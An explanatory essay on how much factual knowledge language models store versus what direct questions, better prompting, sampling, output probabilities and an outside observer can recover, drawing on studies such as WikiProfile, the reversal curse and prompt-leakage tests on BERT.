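# What a language model can say when asked, what prompting can draw out, and what an outside observer could infer from it

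## Three meanings of what a language model knows

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of writing, the likely continuation of a question is often the correct answer. People therefore use such models as sources of facts. How many facts they get depends a good deal on how they ask and how much work they put into the replies.

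*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, as an illustration, not as a recorded test. The answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may still get it right when the user rewords the request or lets the model write out some reasoning first. If no rewording works, the model may still place the club in Manchester, date the gig to the early 1990s, and give correct founding dates and home towns for a few dozen British bands. Someone who collects those replies can rule out the bands that formed too early or in the wrong city and arrive at Oasis, or at least a short list, even though the model never named the band that played there.

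In *tom s shortform*, a short note on the web forum LessWrong, Tom Shlomi writes that talk of what a language model "knows" seems confused to him. He thinks it fails to distinguish between the model's reply to a direct question, the reply that clever prompting can get from it, and what a "smart alien" could tell you after only talking with the model. The note is undated, but it discusses the paper on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022, so it was written then or later.

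Shlomi also claims that even a moderately smart alien with access to GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, could correctly answer far more questions than GPT-3 could under any amount of clever prompting. He gives no argument for this. It may well be true, but how interesting it is depends on details he doesn't specify. If the questions include sums that GPT-3 gets wrong, an alien with good arithmetic could answer more of them without having learned anything from GPT-3. The claim is interesting if the alien starts out ignorant of Earth, so that whatever it ends up believing about British bands must have come through the model. Shlomi's condition that the alien should *only* have interacted with the model suggests he means this, though he doesn't spell it out. The comparison with "any amount" of prompting is also hard to test, because nobody can try every prompt, and an untried one might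 always do better.

*Elicitation* is researchers' term for any procedure that gets a model to show information or ability it has, from rewording a question to training the model further. The alien instead acts as an outside observer, a reasoner (human or machine) that draws its own conclusions from what the model provides.

### How a model arrives at an answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, after "so long and thanks for" the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To produce text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. This is called sampling. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. In practice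 the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick a token other than the most probable one. *Greedy* decoding always picks the most probable token.

A single answer is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities behind it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that the output can change with the phrasing or the decoding method, and that choosing the best token at each step can even lead to a wrong answer when the model gives a correct one a higher probability overall. Some invented numbers show how. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

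P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose that after the Boardwalk question the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "The", because many band names begin with it, and 0.3 to "Oasis", which we count as one token. Greedy decoding picks "The", so the user sees the wrong band. If the most likely name after "The" has a probability of 0.3, the complete wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, well below the 0.3 for "Oasis".

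The prompt is the text a user supplies, and every later probability depends on it. Questions work as prompts because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. Adding a few worked examples or more background changes what is likely to follow, but it does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the network turns a prompt into probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them. As Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is gone when the conversation ends. An outside observer, however, can keep notes across ten thousand conversations and compare them, which is one reason to think it might learn more than any single prompt could draw out.

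The network turns the prompt into the probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. Users of a chat product never see these hidden states, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token over billions of tokens of web text. The resulting base model continues text, which is not the same as answering. When an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with a sentence about the dog crossing the road. These outputs are little evidence of what the model had learned about the moon or French.

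Developers then post-train the model, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where a person or another model has picked the one they prefer, and finally on problems in mathematics and similar fields, where a program can check the answers and reward correct ones. Most of this training makes the model's information easier to get, but some deliberately makes it harder, because the instruction data also include examples where the right response is to refuse.

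*Thinking* is text that a model generates before its final answer. Calderon and colleagues use the word for both chain-of-thought prompting, where the user asks for the reasoning steps, and the reasoning that developers train newer models to produce by default. As described above, each token depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the prompt for the answer.

### What an observer has to work with

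Shlomi's alien gets only text, but other observers have more access, which changes what they could find out about a model that fails the Boardwalk question.

| Kind of access | What the observer gets | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Replies to any prompt it sends | The model names the wrong band nine times in ten |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each candidate token | "Oasis" is a close second |
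| Hidden states | The numbers computed at each layer | A classifier trained on other questions marks "Oasis" as correct |
| Weights | The whole network, to run, alter or train further | A small amount of further training brings the answer out |

People who test models use coarser labels. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, which covers queries, outputs and sometimes the model's thinking, from grey-box access, which adds output probabilities, some internal activity and the option of training the model on one's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the gradients that show how changing each weight would change the output. These labels vary across the field, so it is safer to state what the observer can see. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025)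 calls access grey-box even when the provider returns only an output and its probability. Gekhman and colleagues treat token probabilities as observable from outside and intermediate computations as internal.

Most current third-party evaluations rely on black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). This is mainly for commercial reasons. The companies with the strongest models run them on their own machines and let outsiders send queries but not inspect the models' internals.

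An observer with little access to a model can make up some of the difference with computing power. Someone who sees only text can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times, but rare answers take many samples. If the model produces "Oasis" once in a thousand samples on average, there is still a chance of about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the name never appears in a thousand samples. An observer who can read output probabilities gets the figure by scoring that answer directly. Time matters in much the same way, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as separate from access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week or less.

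What an observer can infer also depends on what they knew beforehand. A historian of the Manchester music scene needs at most one or two hints from the model to get to Oasis, while a newcomer needs dozens of replies and some luck. If both got there from the same transcript, only the newcomer's success would be much evidence about the model. An observer can also have prior knowledge about the model itself. Charnock and colleagues include a description of the training data among the kinds of information that companies could give evaluators, because it lets an evaluator infer, before asking the model anything, what it may have learned.

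### What a failed question is evidence of

Most tests of factual knowledge grade a model's reply to a direct question. Calderon and colleagues object that such tests treat all errors alike. The model may lack the fact, which they call an empty shelf, or it may hold the fact in a form that the question fails to bring out, which they call lost keys. The remedy for a missing fact is a larger model or more training data, while the remedy for an inaccessible one is better post-training or more thinking.

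In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about how people read errors. To test it, they gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let each model continue. On English questions whose answers ran to two tokens or more, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The models may not have known all of those facts, as Sok and colleagues explain, because a person who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Whoever supplies the token also needs to have the answer already, so the result is evidence about where errors come from, not about what an ordinary user could get.

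For abilities, as opposed to facts, linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, whose performance can depend on the format of the prompt, the way the text splits into tokens, or limits on the output. One of its examples is the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to reply in the format the test requires and still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. It would then fail the test for an observer who sees only its text but pass for one who sees the probabilities.

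A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may reach it by a shortcut and so pass a test without the competence the test was supposed to measure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a traveller, Maha, who reaches her destination by following a rule about right turns. The rule works until someone blocks one of the turns or puts her in another city.

Researchers often overlook that failure at a task is weaker evidence about a language model's capacity than success is. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on language models as tools for social science, argues that one failure cannot support a broad claim about missing capacity, because it can have several other causes. The failure may reflect a limit of all language models, or only of the one tested. But the model may also be able to do the task while its alignment training gets in the way, or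 the researcher may have written a bad prompt, and neither of these is a limit of the model.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration unless it states the elicitation used. It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain tasks than differences between versions of the model. Leaving out the elicitation probably matters more now than it did then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from using more computing power while the model generates its output. A direct question with thinking switched off doesn't use that extra computing power.

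If evaluators mistake a model's failure to show a dangerous capability for a lack of that capability, a company may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Charnock and colleagues call this mistake a false negative. For example, a model may decline to answer a question about a weapon because it lacks the information, or because its system prompt (the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text) forbids the answer. An evaluator can't easily tell which from the reply alone, but may be able to after reading the system prompt.

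## Why a direct question misses stored facts

The Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a 1980s Scottish band, says that three former members of Friends Again formed the group with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues test models on this fact, and in one question they ask which band Paterson formed with three guys from Friends Again. A model may have seen the article in training and still get this wrong.

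The question shares a few names with the article but little of its wording, and the model's probabilities depend on the wording. The question also reverses the article's order. The article names the band about forty words before the bassist, so it gave the model practice in predicting "Bobby Paterson" from "Love and Money", but not the reverse. Either difference can make the right name less probable than it would be after the article's own text.

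The program then turns the probabilities into a reply. If another Scottish band has a higher probability than the right one, greedy decoding prints that other band every time, and sampling prints the right one only occasionally. The reply may also name no band, because post-training or the prompt has made "I'm not sure" more likely than any band.

A user who sees one wrong name can't tell which of these things happened, but researchers can partly find out by changing one at a time.

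### Right answers just below the top

The simplest check is to look at the most probable tokens after the top one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on questions from DBpedia, a collection of general facts. The top token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of the top five matched it 57.9% of the time.

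These figures probably overstate what the model had stored. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "ing" would count for "Washington". On questions about popular films, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7% within the top 100 tokens and the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 56.9%, which is odd if the measure tracks stored facts. Still, loose matching alone may not explain the large gap between the scores for the first token and the first five.

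Sampling more than once is the obvious remedy. Researchers measure how far it helps with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the correct answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples.

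But pass@k gives full credit for a list with one right answer and ninety-nine wrong ones, and the asker still has to recognise the right one. This is easy if the answer can be checked, for example by running a program or looking up a name in an archive. If it can't, the usual method is to take the most frequent answer, but that fails here because a correct answer that appears once loses to any wrong answer that appears twice.

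The benefit of repeated sampling also depends on how a model's correct answers are spread across questions. A model that is right 1% of the time across a hundred questions might have a 1% chance on every question, in which case its average pass@100 is 63%. Or it might always get one question right and never the other ninety-nine, in which case its pass@100 stays at 1% and more sampling doesn't help. Real models can have questions like those ninety-nine. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts.

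A model can also reply "unsure" when it has stored the answer. Tao and colleagues used prompts that allowed this reply, and on DBpedia more than half of Llama 3 8B's replies were "unsure", empty or repetitive. In some of these cases, the right answer, or a piece of it, was the second most probable token. When they blocked the tokens for "unsure" during decoding, Llama 3 70B's rate of correct answers on the most popular DBpedia questions rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Blocking those tokens hardly helped either model on the least popular film questions.

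Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that can't output "unsure" has to give some other answer, and many of its other forced answers will be wrong. The experiment also covers only the case where the prompt offered "unsure" as a reply. Post-training can make a model decline even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. This probably hides some answers in the same way, but blocking one word doesn't test that.

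### How WikiProfile separates storing from recalling

Tao and colleagues needed access to output probabilities, but Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile, a set of test questions published in February 2026, to work from text replies alone. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, extract facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and write questions about them. The model also searched the web so they could discard questions with more than one defensible answer. After a manual check, they had 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

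Two of the ten questions test for encoding. In one, the model gets the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. For the band Love and Money, the passage stops after "along with bassist". The other uses the same passage but ends with a question about the missing name. Four more questions test for knowledge, without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one of each pair worded much like the article and the other worded casually. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

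Calderon and colleagues put each question to a model eight times and had another model grade the replies. A question's grade is

g = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

and the model passes the question if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage. It counts as *known* only if the model passes all four of the questions without it.

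This is a much stricter standard than pass@k. If an answer has a 30% chance per sample, it appears at least once in eight samples 94% of the time, but it makes up more than half of them only about 6% of the time. So when a model "fails to recall" a fact in WikiProfile, a user may still be able to get it by asking again.

The grade also leaves out replies that decline to answer, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. Models rarely declined, so this hardly affects the totals, but WikiProfile does not measure what a model knows but leaves unsaid when it hedges.

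Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with thinking on and off and collected about 4.5 million replies. The table gives their results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
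| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

*The two middle columns count encoded facts only.*

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. (Calderon and colleagues give the range as 25–33% in their introduction and 26–34% in their results. The table's figures work out at 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5.)

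Larger models store many more facts, but their ability to recall stored facts improves less. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, the share of facts that the model hasn't encoded drops from 85% to 23%, while the share that it has encoded but can't recall, even with thinking, rises from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise is inevitable because the larger model has stored more facts that it could fail to recall.

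In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model doesn't otherwise know. For facts the model hasn't encoded, the rate is at most about a fifth. This is one reason Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has already stored. Thinking also makes these models' correct answers more consistent across the eight samples.

The Gemma models, which think only when prompted to, do worse. In the 4B, 12B and 27B versions, thinking raises the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct but lowers the chance that nearly all of them are. A few facts that models knew without thinking also became unknown once it was on.

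### How much of the gap is real

The passage may help the model work out the answer, in which case many "encoded" facts were never stored. The passages are long and full of clues, so a model might guess the missing country or profession without having been trained on the article.

Calderon and colleagues took some precautions against guessing. Their selection step rejects answers that a reader could guess from the passage, such as "South Africa" in a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg. They also kept thinking off in the encoding tests, so the model couldn't reason its way to the answer in writing, though a large network could still infer it within its layers. Gemma 3 1B, given the same passages, produced only 14% of the answers, so the passages don't simply give them away. That result is less reassuring about GPT-5, which is presumably much better at guessing.

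Let s be the share of facts that a model has stored, and let r be the rate at which it can infer the others from the passage. The measured encoding rate is then s + (1 − s) × r, which was 95.3% for GPT-5. If GPT-5 could infer half of the facts it hadn't stored, s would still be about 91%. For the gap between storing and recalling to disappear, s would have to fall to about 62%, the share of facts that GPT-5 knew without thinking, and r would have to be about 88%. It would be surprising if GPT-5 could infer that many facts after a filter designed to remove guessable answers. Researchers could easily estimate r by giving models similar passages about events that happened after their training ended.

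A better objection is that the two definitions produce a gap by themselves. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but counts as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, 99% of the facts would count as encoded (1 − 0.1²) and 66% as known (0.9⁴), even though the model was equally good at every question. These numbers are uncomfortably close to GPT-5's.

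GPT-5's results don't fully fit this picture. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so that a single wrong reply meant a fail, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. This would be surprising if they had passed the encoding test by having two tries at it. The failures also concentrate on certain kinds of questions, whereas in the imagined model they would fall anywhere. But the size of the gap depends on how it is defined. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the questions ran in the article's direction, so the gap for those questions is about a sixth rather than a third.

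Wording made little difference, which is surprising because many earlier studies found that models are sensitive to it. Calderon and colleagues compared the formal and casual versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them. But both versions are clear and complete, and users often write worse questions. Comparing overall success rates can also miss changes that cancel out. If casual wording lets a model answer fifty questions it would otherwise miss but makes it miss fifty others, the total stays the same.

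### Rare facts

Gemini 3 Pro encodes almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but it recalls fewer of them when it answers without thinking. Researchers have usually attributed models' worse performance on obscure facts to a lack of capacity for storing them. Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by how many people visit the Wikipedia page, and compared the least visited fifth with the most visited fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

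So storage explains little of the difference for this model, but much more of it for the smaller Gemma models. The result also may not extend to very obscure facts. Developers are likely to include even seldom-visited Wikipedia pages in training, perhaps several times over, so the result doesn't show how well models store a detail from a parish newsletter. Page visits are only a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in the training text.

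### Questions that run backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used facts about imaginary celebrities, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Some of the facts always put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others always put the description first. A person who read the sentence about Barrington could easily answer who directed the film.

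*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argues that the way models learn is part of the explanation. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains a model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film.

More text alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most things come up rarely in text, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order. They trained models on each text a second time with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

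The effect is weaker for the real facts in WikiProfile. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the article's direction and 74% in reverse, and every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. In the larger models, 40–50% of all failures to know a fact occurred only on the reverse questions. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. The effect is probably weaker partly because real facts can appear in the opposite order in other documents, while there were no other documents about the imaginary celebrities.

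On multiple-choice questions with four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one, which would explain the reversal curse.

The evidence doesn't quite support this conclusion. The multiple-choice prompt contains both Bobby Paterson and Love and Money, so the model can check the pair against the band-to-bassist link it learned from the article. It could answer correctly without having learned the link from bassist to band. Some options are also easy to rule out. One of the four bands in the Love and Money question is Friends Again, which is identified in the question as the group the other members came from.

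The result does show that a model can often pick out an answer it can't produce. An asker who can list candidates may therefore still get the band from the model, whichever explanation is right.

### Asking a model for its judgement

Linguists have met a similar problem when testing whether models have learned grammar. They can compare the probabilities a model gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or they can ask the model which sentence is better English. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried both methods on six models, the newest being versions of GPT-3.5. Their four experiments ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to judging whole sentences.

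Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the task became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy explain that a question about a sentence tests both whether the model's probabilities follow the rule and whether the model can report on the rule, so a wrong answer is inconclusive. They also mention that two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of tokens of their choice in one of its GPT-3.5 models, so outside researchers could no longer use the better method on that model.

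Later studies have found that a model's size affects whether its probabilities or its answers to direct questions are more accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while direct questions were more accurate for models with 70 billion or more.

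Although most models did well by both methods, the methods often disagreed about individual pairs of sentences. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and got about 0.25. They also checked whether a model's stated judgements predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, as they might if the model were reporting on itself. They found no sign of this. If they are right, asking a model about a sentence does not reveal its probabilities, and someone who can both ask the model and measure its probabilities has two partly separate sources of evidence.

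In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), asking scored best in nearly every model. The task was scalar inference, such as inferring "not all of the guests left" from "some of the guests left". However, the score was the share of items the model answered "true", so a model that tends to agree would look accurate.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) gives the clearest case where asking a model works better than using its probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, and nothing else to anyone, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Using probabilities was more accurate than chance in every model, and more accurate than asking in small models. But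 in the larger models of the Gemma 4 family, asking which sentence was better was far more accurate. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, got 95.3% right on one version of the question.

Pasternak suspects this is because models seldom write capitals or bold type unprompted, so the low probability of the formatting obscures the comparison between the two sentences. That probability doesn't matter when the model only has to choose between sentences in its prompt.

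To test this, he marked the stressed words with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for probabilities, and the number of cases where asking was significantly better rose from five to twelve. Hu and Levy's warning about failed questions therefore applies to probabilities too, since a model may give a correct sentence a low probability only because of its formatting.

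## What better prompts and reasoning recover

Suppose a model names the wrong band for Bobby Paterson. The user can change the text that comes before the answer. The new text can make clear that the task is to answer a question, or include solved examples that show what a good answer looks like. It can resemble the opening of a document, such as an encyclopedia entry on Scottish pop groups, where the right name is more likely to come next than it would be in a chat. It can also supply related facts, such as the names of the other members, which make the right name more probable without stating it.

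These effects were easiest to see in 2020, because the original GPT-3 was a base model. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented with it that summer, tried to make it imitate another writer. When his prompt included the full title or the Amazon summary, GPT-3 produced generic, review-style praise, and he had to shorten the prompt considerably. A good text predictor should produce such praise, because reviews usually follow a summary on Amazon.

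*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) discusses a prompt made up of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 most often fails on this prompt by adding more French, because nothing shows that the French passage has ended. A more reliable prompt puts "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, which makes a translation almost the only plausible continuation.

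They also argue that solved examples mostly show GPT-3 which task to do, and don't teach it the task. This is plausible for translation, because ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from. In the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the "French:" and "English:" prompt with no examples scored 33.3, while their reconstruction of OpenAI's prompt with ten examples scored 27.9. In the 6.7-billion version, the prompt with no examples did slightly worse, scoring 23.5 against 25.1. Adding one example to the "French:" and "English:" prompt lowered its score in both versions, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

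This is thin evidence for a general claim. It comes from one translation task, and OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples (38.3 and 36.4) were higher than any Reynolds and McDonell got. Their reconstructions mostly scored below OpenAI's published figures, so the two sets may not be comparable. Newer models rarely need carefully written examples, but according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 review, they can still be sensitive to phrasing and the requested output format.

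### Gwern's rule

On 17 July 2020 Gwern told other GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so the failure had been his. This is sound advice about single failures, but a success is evidence of knowledge rather than proof, and a long run of failures can be stronger evidence of missing knowledge than the rule suggests.

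A right answer may be a lucky guess. If a model has no information except that the answer is one of forty British bands, each guess has a 2.5% chance of being right, and a hundred guesses will include the right band 92% of the time (1 − 0.975^100). Finding the right band somewhere in a hundred replies is therefore almost no evidence that the model stored the fact. Getting it on the first try is much better evidence. If someone keeps changing the prompt until the right answer appears and reports only the prompt that worked, readers can't tell how many guesses it took.

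In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 1,500 benchmark problems, kept an average of about 20 rewordings per problem, and gave them to eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Mistral 7B correctly answered 54.8% of the original questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score rises to 92.4% if a question counts as correct when the model gets any version of it right. But with four options, random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 20 independent tries 99.7% of the time, so this rise shows little about what Mistral 7B had stored. Its rise from 9.0% to 46.6% on hard mathematics problems is more impressive because those problems have no options to choose from.

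### Prompts that carry the answer

A prompt can also supply the answer itself, as Sok and colleagues openly did when they provided the first token. This is harder to notice when a program has written the prompt.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) compares ways of prompting BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, to recall facts. The test facts had one-word answers, as in "Dante was born in ___". With prompts written by people, BERT got 31.1% right. It got 42.2% with prompts from AutoPrompt, a program that searches for words that raise the score on a separate set of training facts. AutoPrompt's prompt for a person's citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". The paper's own method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the lists of numbers that the network receives in place of words. With it, BERT got 48.6%.

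The higher test scores may overstate how many more facts BERT held than the handwritten prompts had shown. None of the training facts appeared in the test, but the two sets shared patterns. A simple classifier that counts words and doesn't use BERT got 24.6% of the test facts right after seeing only the training facts. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

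To check whether a prompt could carry such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which holds no facts. OptiPrompt still produced some right answers, which can only have come from the training facts through the prompt. They then divided the test facts into those that the word-counting classifier or a randomised BERT trained on the same data could predict, and those that neither could.

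| Prompt | All facts | Predictable from the training facts | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

*Percentage of blanks that BERT filled in correctly.*

AutoPrompt beats handwritten prompts by 11 points overall but by only 2.4 points on the facts that the controls couldn't predict. OptiPrompt beats handwritten prompts by 8.7 points on those facts, so it probably recovered some facts from BERT, unless it found patterns that the controls missed.

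One of AutoPrompt's prompts is an extreme example of the problem. It was meant to bring out the position a person held, and it contains the word "consecrated". BERT completed it with "bishop" for every person in the test, so the prompt would have seemed to work perfectly if it had been tried only on bishops.

This suggests a simple test for leakage, which needs no access to the weights. Keep the prompt, replace the subject with others of the same kind whose answers differ, and see how often the original answer still comes back:

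contribution of the subject = P(answer | prompt with the right subject) − average P(answer | prompt with other subjects)

Someone who can see only the model's text can estimate both terms by asking repeatedly. If a prompt produces "Love and Money" 60% of the time for Bobby Paterson and 55% of the time for other bassists, the prompt itself accounts for nearly all of the 60%. If the second figure is 2%, the model is using something about Paterson. The "bishop" prompt scores zero.

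The test doesn't catch answers that the subject's name gives away. BERT could answer that BMW produces the BMW E9 without having learned anything about that car. An invented name with the same clue, such as "BMW Q94", can be used to check for this. If the model still answers "BMW", it didn't need a stored fact about the E9. A prompt that passes both checks can still have produced a lucky guess, so it helps to repeat them with several facts.

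### What a failed search can rule out

Suppose someone draws n prompts at random from some large collection and all of them fail. If a share p of the collection would have worked, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, then, p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 3% after 100 failed prompts but 35% after seven, so seven attempts could easily have missed a prompt that works. The bound applies only to the collection that the prompts came from. A hundred failed polite rewordings of the Paterson question don't rule out success with an encyclopedia-style opening or with thinking switched on.

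Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, call a question "absent" from a model if every wording they tried fails, but they note that another wording might still succeed. The typical question in their six benchmarks had seven to ten wordings. Other language models checked whether the wordings meant the same thing, and human annotators agreed with those checks 97–98% of the time.

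In another comparison, four models answered each question five times, with either five different wordings or the same wording repeated. Using different wordings raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points, depending on the model and benchmark, but lowered the share with all five answers correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. For someone looking for a fact, varying the wording is therefore a better first step than resampling.

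A couple of rewordings aren't enough, though. Thakur and colleagues identified the problems on which at least one rewording in their full set changed whether the answer was correct. A single random rewording exposed 30% of these problems, five exposed 74%, and ten exposed 93%. Finding the one prompt that works best on average isn't enough either, because different facts may need different prompts. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, a 2024 study of mostly older models, found that the models held more facts than the best single template revealed.

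Gwern's rule is right that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge, if "prove" means to show conclusively. But failing to find the knowledge after a wide search is still evidence that the model lacks it, and that evidence gets stronger as the prompts become more varied.

### How much wording still matters

How wide a search needs to be depends on how sensitive models are to wording, which researchers disagree about. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have written something else. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged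 whether the written replies were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

This is a large correction, and Hua and colleagues backed it up with human graders. However, the human grades also show that answers to individual questions can change with the template even when the average score is stable. Across six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues call this variation minimal, which may be true for ranking models, but it matters to someone who wants the answer to one particular question.

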